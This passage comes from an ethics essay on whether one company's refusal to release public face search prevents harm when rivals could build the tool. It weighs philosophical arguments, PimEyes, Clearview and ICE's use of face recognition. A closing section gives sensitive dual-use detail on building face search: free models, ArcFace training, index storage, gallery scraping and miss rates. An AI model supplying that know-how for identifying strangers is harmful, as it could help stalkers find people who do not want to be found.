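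Larger groups make this harder. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that each actor gains less from its own restraint as the group grows, while the temptation to defect stays the same. Dasdan also notes that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, but only if they are patient, the game has no known end and everyone can see what the others do. The last condition did not hold for Clearview, because police forces were using its app before most of the industry had heard of it, so rivals could not respond.

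A more serious problem is that the newcomers may never have shared the taboo. In the illustration, suppose three of the ten developers are newcomers with a 30% chance of releasing whether or not the taboo holds. The overall chance of a release then rises from 58% to 84%, about the same as with no taboo. I therefore expect a taboo to work well in an industry of a few established companies and poorly once newcomers can build the product.

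### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer who wants to release a face recognition tool may also use the pessimistic case as a moral defence, arguing that building the tool harms nobody if others will build it anyway.

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Glover (2003) examines this defence through a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that somebody else would take the job. Glover notes that people used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa, and that it would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer. Few people find the argument convincing in such cases, but it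 is hard to refute for anyone who, like Glover, judges actions mainly by their consequences.

One common answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this works because, as the philosopher David Lyons had pointed out, the question needs a full description of the act. The scientist is proposing only that qualified scientists accept weapons jobs that equally qualified people would otherwise take. If everyone did that, the result would be the same as before.

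Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do something useful instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. A refusal on principle may slightly change what colleagues regard as respectable work, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a deception for years, and the habit of deceiving may spread to the rest of their life.

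Side effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. A small party that loses votes looks less electable and then loses more, and a currency can collapse in the same way. People therefore have a reason to do their part even when their own vote or purchase does not directly decide the outcome. The argument about the taboo is similar, because each company that stays out of face search makes it a little easier for the next one to stay out.

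Glover concedes that side effects don't always decide the question. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Google's position in 2011 was clearly more like Russell's.

Some people would refuse to take part in a wrong even if refusing changed nothing. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may have to let lies into the world but need not help them in. Glover admires the character of people who live this way but doubts the principle, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal. His doubt seems fair for a company deciding whether to release face search. Avoiding complicity is a reason to refuse, but it does not help a woman whom a stalker finds through another company's website.

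### Complicity and shares of a joint harm

Other philosophers deny that a person's responsibility depends on the difference they make. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* uses the bombing of Dresden as an example. One airman may have had no effect on the number of dead, but he has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. If a former airman didn't care about what had happened because his own plane made no difference, something would be wrong with him.

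The idea of complicity fits an engineer inside Clearview, or a firm that knowingly supplies such a company, fairly well. It fits rival developers less well, because they don't act together. Google would not have joined Clearview's project by launching its own. Complicity concerns what people are responsible for, so it can show that a release is blameworthy without showing that a refusal would protect anyone.

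Another reply concerns harms made up of many small contributions. In Glover's example, 100 bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm, rather than for none.

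Elga (2023) supports this conclusion with a proof in *Against the no-difference argument*. A machine causes its victim discomfort, and a thousand people can each raise its power by one level. The victim can't tell any two neighbouring levels apart, but level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible. Suppose that no single step makes the victim worse off, and that taking one is therefore permissible.

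Compare two lotteries. The first picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and the second picks one from 1 to 1,000. Whatever number comes up, the second lottery is one level higher, so choosing it should be permissible too. But the lotteries have the same chances of every level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort where the first has the same chance of none. The second is obviously worse, so the two assumptions can't both be true.

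Elga's proof is persuasive about small contributions, such as one more website that lets a scraper copy its photographs, but it doesn't cover cases where someone else would make the contribution instead. If somebody else will raise their hand whenever I lower mine, the machine ends up at the same level either way.

Derek Parfit tried to deal with cases where no single act makes a difference by looking at sets of acts. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither shooter made the victim worse off, but together they did. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, describes the error Parfit had in mind as thinking that only an act's own effects can make it right or wrong. Parfit's solution remains controversial, and *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) argues that it rests on the wrong comparison and that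 such groups of acts do not make anyone worse off in these cases.

Even if Parfit is right, his solution applies more naturally to two companies that have both released face search than to one that releases it because another would have. In the second case the other company hasn't acted yet, so there is no second act to count.

### How good the substitute has to be

The replacement defence succeeds when a close substitute is certain and immediate. A start-up that copied PimEyes today, with the same gallery, price and rules, might add very little harm if its customers would otherwise have used PimEyes.

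Each departure from those conditions weakens the defence. Suppose a release would cause 10 units of harm a year for ten years. If the developer refuses, there is an 80% chance that a substitute appears after two years and does half as much harm per year. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.8 × 8 × 5 = 32 units rather than 100, so refusing prevents about two-thirds of the expected harm, even though someone else will probably release a substitute.

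Arms dealers face the same questions about substitutes. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses Philip Hammond, a British foreign secretary who played down the sale of British tear gas to the Hong Kong police on the grounds that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies that a seller has to know not only that others are willing to sell, but also which products they offer, how much, when and at what price, and whether their governments might block the sale. An additional seller can also push prices down, letting a regime buy more weapons.

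Christensen adds that buyers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality, so a seller should presume that its sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. A seller who never checked has still acted badly, even if the sale turns out to have made no difference. The Stimson Center, an American security research institute, also criticizes the Trump administration for arguing in 2019 that other suppliers would make the sale anyway, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It says this argument inflates the risks of refusing a sale and distorts policy.

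By this standard, Google could not have used the replacement defence in 2011, because the closest substitute was years away and nobody knew how good it would be. Clearview's case is less certain, because PimEyes already existed in some form. But police officers thought Clearview's tool was better than anything they had tried, which is good evidence that its release made a difference.

Christensen also argues that some harms add up even when a regime would have got the weapons anyway. The regime's victims may reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care about them, and each additional seller who shows that contempt adds to the harm. People could be harmed in a similar way if a company they trusted with their family photographs used the photographs to identify them to strangers. This harm seems real, but small compared with the harm of being found.

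### Leaving the market to careless firms

A careful developer might accept all this and still think it should release its face recognition tool, because a worse developer would otherwise take its place. Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons, learns that if he turns down a job making them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George's integrity gave him a strong reason to refuse anyway.

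MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants this about George but argues that in many other cases the person should take the job. The difference a worker makes is what they do minus what their replacement would have done. If a doctor saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the doctor's difference is one life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company may do no more harm than a replacement would, and can give away a large salary. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

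MacAskill's argument requires that the worker do no more harm than the replacement would, or at least do enough good to outweigh the difference, and not intend the harm. He doesn't extend it to work such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp, and he accepts that people in morally doubtful jobs can burn out or absorb their colleagues' values.

Other work makes the effect of a replacement less certain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, notes that a replacement leaves another position empty, which someone else may fill, so the full effect depends on a chain of moves. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill helped to found, put less emphasis on replaceability than it had before in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It had come to think that if a person turns down a skilled job, often nobody suitable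 takes it. It adds that if a job does a lot of harm and a replacement would have done half of it anyway, turning the job down still prevents a lot of harm.

Face search partly supports the argument about careless firms. Google and Facebook stayed out, and the companies that entered had fewer scruples about whose face a customer could search for. Perhaps a large company would have required consent, honoured requests for removal and answered to regulators. PimEyes takes some precautions, and its chief executive told Allyn that it blocked access in 27 countries because it feared governments would target protesters. But Allyn found that its opt-out did not always remove a person's pictures.

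The analogy with jobs is limited, though, because George's laboratory has only one vacancy, while a market has room for many companies. If George takes the job, the enthusiast can't, but a careful company's release keeps a careless one out only if it takes enough of the customers. The customers who matter most are those the careful company would turn away. If Google had offered a search limited to people who had agreed to be found, PimEyes could still have sold subscriptions to anyone who wanted to look up somebody who hadn't.

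## The case that many suppliers are safer than a few

Some people believe that releasing face search makes the world better, contrary to the assumption behind the arguments so far. They think the danger is that only the police and a few large companies will be able to search by face. If they are right, Google's refusal to release face search in 2011 did some harm, and it is fortunate that no company can hold the technology back alone.

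Giorgi Gobronidze, who bought PimEyes in December 2021, defended public access to face search in *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik. The interviewer asked whether he had hesitated because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM could build face search but had not opened it to the public. Gobronidze replied that such companies already collect far more about people than PimEyes does. He said technology kept "within the circle of a narrow group" is more likely to become very dangerous, so it was right to make it public.

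Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a similar argument about AI in general. At a company conference in September 2026, he said the safe path was to "distribute this technology widely and create the right checks and balances", according to the L.A. Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns*. He was not talking about face search, although Meta announced new smart glasses at the same event. He offers two thought experiments in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. If only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to fix their systems.

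These examples work because people can use the same tool to defend themselves against others who use it. A second lawyer can answer the first, and a programmer who finds a hole can close it. Face search mostly doesn't offer this defence. If a stalker photographs a woman on a train and learns her name, her own PimEyes subscription can't undo that. She could have searched for herself earlier and asked websites to take her pictures down, but the stalker's access does nothing to help her.

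In *The Future is for Everyone*, a commentary on Zuckerberg's essay, Daly objects that billions of people would be running agents that one company supplies and controls: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." PimEyes has the same problem on a smaller scale. Subscribers can send in faces, but the company holds the gallery and decides who may search. Gobronidze told Netzpolitik that PimEyes cut off Russia after the invasion of Ukraine because he didn't want Russians searching for Ukrainian soldiers. That was probably a good decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that public access makes the technology safe.

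This argument depends more on who can search than on the number of suppliers. A single public website gives everyone access, which ten companies selling only to police would not do. Extra suppliers help mainly by making it harder for one owner or one government to cut off public access.

### Power in official hands

There is good evidence for the fear of concentrated power. On 10 January 2026, Nicole Cleland was driving behind an agent of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, in Minnesota. She volunteers with a group that observes ICE. The agent stopped, walked up to her car and addressed her by name, although they had never met. He told her he had face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*. Local activists say agents told at least seven Americans in the area that they were being recorded with the technology.

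Agents there used both Clearview and Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. The two databases behind the app together hold more than 1.2 billion records, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Na rozpoznání obličeje stačí agentům ICE aplikace v mobilu*. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times since June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, calls the app a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status.

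Restraint by consumer companies does little to reduce this imbalance. Mobile Fortify uses technology from the Japanese company NEC and the government's own galleries, so agents would have had it whatever Google or Facebook decided. Clearview's settlement, which keeps its gallery from private companies and individuals, arguably makes the imbalance worse. Public access would reduce the agents' power only if ordinary people could use the same technology to hold them to account.

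### Mutual transparency

The novelist David Brin has argued since the 1990s, including in his book *The Transparent Society*, that people are freest when everyone knows enough to hold everyone else accountable. He returns to the argument in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, where he doubts that laws against looking will ever bind the powerful. He expects elites to control the decision about who counts as a dangerous elite, and to exploit every exception. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, he recommends "sousveillance", or watching the powerful from below. Officials could still look at citizens, but they would face tight limits on how they used what they saw.

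Brin illustrates this with a restaurant. Diners could easily eavesdrop on the next table, but they rarely do, because the people at that table would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, the diners would seem to have more privacy, but a snoop could listen at the screen without anyone seeing.

I think the analogy, though appealing, counts against PimEyes. The site doesn't notify people when someone searches for their face, and they have no way to find out who did. A face search tool that followed Brin's principle would identify searchers to the people they looked up, which would presumably deter many stalkers and some honest users.

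Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, raises a different objection, that information is worth more to people who already have power, so sharing it equally doesn't make people equal. If a police officer demands your identification, the officer can search databases, create a record in your name or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives you nothing comparable. Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent. Taken literally, this means that information x is worth x^a to someone with power a. If x rises from 2 to 10 for everyone, a person with power 1 gains 8 and a person with power 2 gains 96, so the gap between them grows.

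Brin replies that secrecy lets elites exploit differences in power even more. He adds that citizens can gain power by joining unions, campaign groups and looser online networks. He and Schneier agree about watching the police. Schneier describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded a detective questioning him. The detective later denied under oath that any questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. Brin and Schneier disagree about whether ordinary people should have to be equally visible. Crespo didn't need face search, because he already knew who the detective was.

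Masked immigration agents are a harder case because many hide their names as well as their faces. In 2025, activists used PimEyes to identify at least 20 ICE officers, according to a letter of complaint that US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) sent to the company. The activists' leader, Dominick Skinner, said the tool could identify a person with as little as 35% of the face visible. Skinner's website, ICE List, publishes the names of agents but not their addresses.

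This is a real but small use of public face search against official power. Twenty officers is very few compared with the 100,000 alleged uses of Mobile Fortify. Even at ICE List, AI and face recognition produced only a small part of the identifications, according to the Portuguese magazine Sábado's *"ICE List", o site europeu que expõe a identidade dos agentes*. Others came from leaks, from neighbours, and from hotel and bar staff who had seen agents' identity cards. About 500 volunteers help check the information.

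In October 2026, a non-profit published the names and work contact details of more than 41,000 Homeland Security employees and contractors. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the hackers behind the leak said staff "have our information, so it's only fair that we have theirs". This was mutual transparency on a far larger scale than ICE List, and it came from a leak, not from face search. It also exposed people regardless of what they had done.

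Brin's critics expect the powerful to retaliate. In *Liquid Surveillance*, the novelist Peter Watts says he worried that those in charge would harshly punish people for watching them, though he never objected to the watching itself. Three days after the agent called Cleland by name, Homeland Security emailed to say that she had lost her trusted-traveller status, which gave her faster airport and border checks. The department gave no reason, so the connection is unproven. But even if Cleland had learned the agent's name, she could not have done anything similar to him. Skinner set up ICE List in the Netherlands after the homeland security secretary warned that Americans who identified agents would face arrest.

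Skinner's move supports one part of the case for many suppliers, because a government can't easily shut down a website or search tool in another country. For the same reason, it is hard for a court to help someone whom a foreign tool has exposed.

### What ordinary users gain

Much of the case for public access rests on uses outside government. Gobronidze told Allyn that people can use PimEyes to protect themselves from scams or to check whether someone has stolen their identity. In the Netzpolitik interview, he said that most users were women and that the company had removed more than 10,000 images from other websites since the beginning of 2022, about 90% of them revenge porn (sexual images posted without the subject's consent). Adult performers used the site to trace copies of their pictures, and charities used it to look for missing people and victims of trafficking. If these numbers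 are roughly right, the site has helped some people a great deal.

Gobronidze's evidence that the harm is small is much weaker. He said there were "zero cases" of crimes committed through PimEyes, on the grounds that the company would disclose information if the police asked. But a victim who doesn't know about the search has no reason to send the police to PimEyes. He also said that stalkers would not pay 370 euros a month for the unlimited plan. That plan had about 150 users, and the company had recently banned 25 for suspicious activity, though some of them may only have been sharing an account. When the interviewer suggested that PimEyes would always be more useful to stalkers than to victims, he conceded that this might be true in theory.

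Most of the benefits don't require a tool that lets anyone search for anyone. Someone who is blind or has face blindness (an inability to recognise even familiar faces) mainly needs help identifying friends and colleagues, since other people don't know strangers' names either.

| Use | Faces the gallery needs | Who needs to search |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a blind or face-blind person | People they know, who can give consent | That person |
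| Identifying police officers | Officers of one force | Anyone |
| Finding copies of one's own pictures | The open internet | Each person, for their own face |
| Looking for missing people | The open internet | Vetted organisations |
| Checking an online date or seller | The open internet | Anyone, for any face |

Only the last use needs what PimEyes sells. Searches of smaller galleries are also more accurate. With a gallery of 1,000 officers and a false-match rate of one in a million, only about one search in a thousand would return a wrong officer. In 2020, Christopher Howell told the city council of Portland, Oregon, that he was helping to develop face recognition to use on the city's police, according to Slashdot's *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police*, which quotes The New York Times. He was objecting to a proposed ban that covered private organisations as well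 as the police. An exception for galleries of on-duty officials would have met his concern without making everyone else searchable.

Limiting users to searches for their own pictures is more difficult. Gobronidze said that verifying users' identities would turn PimEyes into a "data accumulating monster". This seems overstated, because the company could ask for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photograph, as a phone does when it unlocks. That would stop most searches for strangers, but it would also stop some legitimate searches, such as a husband looking for leaked pictures of his wife.

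Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who favours a ban, told Allyn that governments and companies use the benefits of face recognition as a pretext for expanding their power and profits. His view is too dismissive of the people PimEyes has helped, but the benefits are a much better argument for limited tools than for unlimited ones.

### Prices and errors

Competition usually lowers prices and improves products. Cheaper face search would help low-income victims of revenge porn, but it would help stalkers just as much. A more accurate tool leads to fewer wrongful arrests but also finds more people who don't want to be found.

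The argument about exposing errors is better. Journalists could test PimEyes because anyone can use it. The Intercept searched for computer-generated faces of children and got back many pictures of real children, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facial recognition tool PimEyes allegedly could contribute to child exploitation*. PimEyes later blocked searches for children's faces, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). Clearview, by contrast, could block results for Hill's face. Secret tools are harder to check, but independent testers could examine a police tool without the public having access to it, so this argument supports outside testing more than it supports having many suppliers.

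### The historical test

David Hornbein also offers a more theoretical defence of acting alone in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 post on LessWrong. He argues that people who defied the consensus have done far more good than harm. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Conformity, loyalty, punishment and other forces already discourage independent action, and Hornbein thinks a general rule of deference would add to them.

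Bostrom and colleagues concede some of this in the paper that proposes their principle of conformity. They write that, judging by history, "it is not at all clear" that universal adoption of the principle would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. According to Hornbein, an earlier version of the paper acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

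One reply is that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose 100 people act alone, and five of them each do 100 units of good while the other 95 each do 4 units of harm. The total is 500 − 380 = +120. If each failure does 6 units of harm instead, the total is 500 − 570 = −70. The same five heroes appear in the history books either way, so a list of heroes can't show whether acting alone does more good than harm.

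Another reply is that the curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, because it made them more likely to act and so partly offset their timidity. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this has changed in science, where originality now wins prizes, so the curse may be more dangerous than it used to be. This seems even more true of technology start-ups, whose investors reward founders for ignoring conventional opinion. Armstrong defends that culture, arguing that a market economy needs people to pursue ideas that most others think worthless. But when an ordinary start-up fails, the losses fall mainly on its founders and investors, whereas a face search company can harm people who never dealt with it even if it succeeds commercially.

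The heroes also differ from face search companies in who disagreed with them. A commenter on Hornbein's post notes that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that publication would harm the public. Google, on the other hand, gave up a product it might have made money from. Hartzog says in his interview with Allyn that the large companies' reluctance shows how harmful the technology is. Those companies also had reputations and lawsuits to worry about, so their reluctance doesn't prove harm, but it is better evidence of harm than the officials' silence was.

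Letting outsiders vote, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, might justify Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak the Pentagon Papers, since many people would presumably have wanted him to. It is much less likely to justify PimEyes, because the outsiders are the people whose faces it searches, and most of them would probably not vote to let any stranger look them up.

Hornbein doesn't defend all unilateral action. He accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, and says that people who want others to hold back should rely on "arguments about specific harms, not vague heuristics". Opponents of public face search can meet that standard by pointing to a stalker following a stranger home, or to a dictator using the technology, a danger Schmidt named years before PimEyes opened.

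## How hard it is to build independently

The value of one firm's refusal depends heavily on how many other developers could build the same tool. In the constant-rate model of delay, if each developer has roughly a 10% chance of releasing face search in any year, one abstention adds 20 months to the expected wait for the first release when three developers could build it, but only about nine hours when a hundred could.

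There is some evidence both that many developers can build face recognition independently and that few can, because a developer may be able to do one part of the job and not another. More than a hundred developers have built a face recognition model and entered it in a federal test, but only a handful are publicly known to have gathered enough faces from the internet to identify a stranger with such a model.

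### What a developer needs

A face search tool has five parts, and most of them are cheap or free.

| Part | Where a newcomer can get it | How scarce it is |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | Free download, or a paid cloud service | Plentiful |
| Training data | Research collections and copies of them | Plentiful, but the best collections are private |
| Gallery | Years of scraping, or a company that has already done it | Scarce |
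| Search index | Free software on rented or bought computers | Plentiful |
| Interface | Ordinary web or phone programming | Plentiful |

InsightFace, a public code project, offers trained models that anyone can download. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) used three of them in its experiments. A developer who doesn't want to run a model can rent one. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) compared five cloud services that score how alike two faces are. The team got access to four, including Amazon's, through ordinary paid subscriptions.

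Training a new model takes millions of photographs sorted by person, and sorting them by hand is slow. Knott and colleagues spent 200 hours checking about 61,000 faces, or 12 seconds a picture. At that speed, 10 million pictures would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Developers now leave most of this to software. For WebFace260M, a collection of 260 million pictures, researchers cleaned the data with an existing recognition model, trained a better model on the result and repeated the process. Each good public model therefore makes the next training set easier to produce. Even so, Knott and colleagues think only governments and large technology companies have big collections with accurate labels.

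The search index mainly requires storage. ArcFace, a widely used free model, turns each face into 512 numbers. At four bytes a number, that is about 2 kilobytes per face, so 3 billion faces need about 6 terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary hard drives. Fast searching needs more expensive memory or some compression, but good software for it is free, such as Faiss, which Facebook released in 2017.

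Nobody has to sort the gallery by person, but collecting its billions of pictures takes a program that runs for years, often against the wishes of the owners of the websites it copies and in some countries against the law.

### How quickly the methods spread

In 2014, researchers at Facebook published DeepFace, a neural network that could tell whether two photographs showed the same person almost as well as people could. It was right about 97.35% of the 6,000 pairs of news photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the usual test at the time. Facebook trained it on 4.4 million of its users' photographs, which it did not share.

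The lead did not last long. In June 2014 a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported more than 99% on the same test. Its leader, Xiaoou Tang, co-founded the face recognition company SenseTime that year. In 2015 Google's FaceNet reached 99.63%, with about 22 errors, after training on more than 100 million private photographs.

Google kept its training photographs and finished model private but published the method. Programmers at Carnegie Mellon University soon wrote OpenFace, a free program based on Google's design. They used a smaller network and had only about 500,000 public photographs to train it on. OpenFace scored about 93%, so knowing the method was not yet enough to match Google's model.

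Microsoft narrowed the gap considerably in 2016 by releasing MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. In 2018, researchers led from Imperial College London published ArcFace, which they trained on a cleaned version of that collection. Its free models score about 99.8%, or about 11 errors in 6,000 pairs. Publicly available software had passed Google's published score within three years.

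ArcFace's main idea is small enough to describe in a paragraph. The network places every face on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions, where a small angle between two faces means that they look alike. During training, each person has a central point on the sphere, and θ is the angle between a photograph and its own person's centre. Earlier methods rewarded the network according to cos θ. ArcFace uses

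cos(θ + m),

where m is usually 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The network then has to pull each person's photographs much closer together to earn the same reward. A programmer can make this change in a few lines, so a company that kept the idea to itself would probably not have kept its advantage for long.

These scores somewhat overstate the accuracy of the free models. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 47% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild also appear in a training set used for ArcFace. On tests of this kind, the overlap raised accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points. Google's and ArcFace's scores are only about 0.2 points apart, so it isn't certain that ArcFace is better.

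The overlap matters more for face search, because most strangers are not celebrities and have never been in a public training set. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, found that a model ranked the right person first about 80% of the time for people in its training set and 76% for everyone else. Dai and colleagues ran a much stricter test, comparing four random web pictures of each of 150,000 people whom their checks had not found in the training set of a public ArcFace model.

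The model missed 18.5% of true matches when its threshold allowed one false match in a million, and 45% when it allowed one in 100 million. Searching a gallery of billions requires something like the stricter threshold, and even then a search of 3 billion faces could return up to 30 wrong ones.

A searcher needs only one good match, so a model that misses 45% of matches can still be useful. If five pictures of a person are online and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.45^5, or about 2%. The misses are not fully independent, though, because a blurred photograph of the stranger spoils every comparison. Picture quality also matters a great deal. When Dai and colleagues used the first four pictures listed for each person, which tend to look more alike, the model missed only 3% at the same setting. A free model therefore seems good enough for a stalker, who can check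 the candidates by eye, but probably not for a police force that might arrest one of them.

Language models have spread faster. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model whose files anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed ones, and the best American one about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Free face recognition software took about three years to match the system in Google's paper. The comparison probably understates how hard face search is to copy, because a language model's files provide the whole capability, while face search also needs a gallery, which does not come with ArcFace.

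### How many developers have a good model

The best count of developers comes from NIST's federal tests. Developers send NIST their algorithms, and NIST tests them on photographs the developers never see. In its one-to-many test, NIST searches for a face in a large gallery and records how often the algorithm misses a person who is there. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that only 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery return a match, which stops developers from lowering their miss rate by accepting more false matches.

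In 2019 the one-to-many test covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. By February 2023 it covered more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Seven newcomers joined in September 2026 and three more in the following update. The separate one-to-one test gained 13 newcomers in October and November, including universities in Brazil and Germany.

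The leading developers come from several countries. Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N* reported that in February 2026 the top ten for matching visa photographs to border photographs included NEC, Toshiba and Panasonic of Japan, CloudWalk and Megvii of China, and Idemia of France. SenseTime has been on an American export blacklist since 2019, yet its newest algorithm ranked third in the September mugshot test. Losing access to some American technology evidently did not stop it from building one of the most accurate algorithms.

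The best developers are only slightly ahead on easy pictures. Idemia's algorithm missed 0.05% of mugshot searches, or about 5 in 10,000, in a gallery of 1.6 million, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*. Idemia still led in September, when Panasonic's ninth-placed algorithm missed 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*.

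TrueSight Laboratories, an American company that does not appear to have a website, placed fifth in September as a first-time entrant. An unknown firm can clearly match the established ones on its first public attempt, although TrueSight's developers may have had years of experience elsewhere.

The gap is wider for lower-ranked developers, and it grows with the size of the gallery. The median algorithm roughly represents a developer in about fiftieth place, though it is probably a little worse than that developer's because some of the algorithms are old.

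| People in the gallery | Misses, SenseTime's newest algorithm | Misses, median algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| 3 million | 0.07% | 1.24% |
| 6 million | 0.14% | 2.58% |
| 12 million | 1.95% | 10.34% |

The median developer misses six people in a thousand when searching a gallery of 640,000 people, and one in ten when searching 12 million. The lower error rate hardly matters to someone trying to identify a stranger in a medium-sized city. PimEyes and Clearview search billions of pictures, far more than any gallery in the table, so the test gives little evidence of how many developers could run a good search of the whole web. TrueSight ranked second in galleries of up to 1.6 million people and third at 3 million, but ranked lower in the largest galleries.

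Hard pictures make face search worse for everyone, but they don't leave it to one or two firms. On mugshots, sixteen developers were within 0.01 percentage points of one another in the one-to-one test. A photograph taken secretly in a bar is more like a picture from a self-service border kiosk, where travellers may not face the camera. Even the leaders missed nearly 4% on kiosk pictures, compared with about 0.15% on the visa test. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* argues that face recognition is "not a commodity", and it is right that buyers should care about this difference. But the leading developers were also fairly close together on kiosk pictures. SenseTime missed 3.72%, and Innovatrics, Paravision and ROC missed between 4.09% and 4.17%.

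NIST reopened its one-to-many test on 30 November 2026 with a minimum accuracy standard for new entrants. They must first miss no more than 2.5% of matches in the one-to-one visa test, at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that about seven in ten of the one-to-one algorithms NIST had tested would pass. The rule may slow growth in the number of entrants without changing how many developers could build a usable model.

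The NIST count could overestimate or underestimate N. It leaves out some capable developers, because entry is voluntary and NIST does not test cloud services, as Knott and colleagues note. It also includes many companies that may never have scraped a website, because they sell to airports, banks and governments, which bring their own galleries. The count also does not show how many of the algorithms depend on the same few public models and training sets.

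### What it took to collect the faces

Clearview shows that a small team could build a face recognition system. According to Hill's 2020 article in The New York Times, Hoan Ton-That hired one engineer to help write a program that collected pictures from websites and another to improve a recognition algorithm based on academic papers. Peter Thiel put in $200,000 in 2017, and the company had raised about $7 million by the time of the article. Even if Clearview had spent all of that on its first 3 billion images, each would have cost less than a quarter of a cent.

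Keeping up with Clearview now would be much harder. Its gallery had passed 60 billion images by May 2025, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, about 20 times the 3 billion it held at the start of 2020. The company therefore added roughly 340 images a second for more than five years. A newcomer could probably still collect 3 billion, but websites have had years to learn how Clearview did it, and some photographs that were public in 2018 are now private or gone.

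PimEyes operates with about a dozen staff. Its gallery has barely grown since 2023, and Lupa.cz recently put it at around 3 billion faces. Either PimEyes is near the limit of what a company of its size can collect without using social media, or it doesn't need more faces to sell subscriptions.

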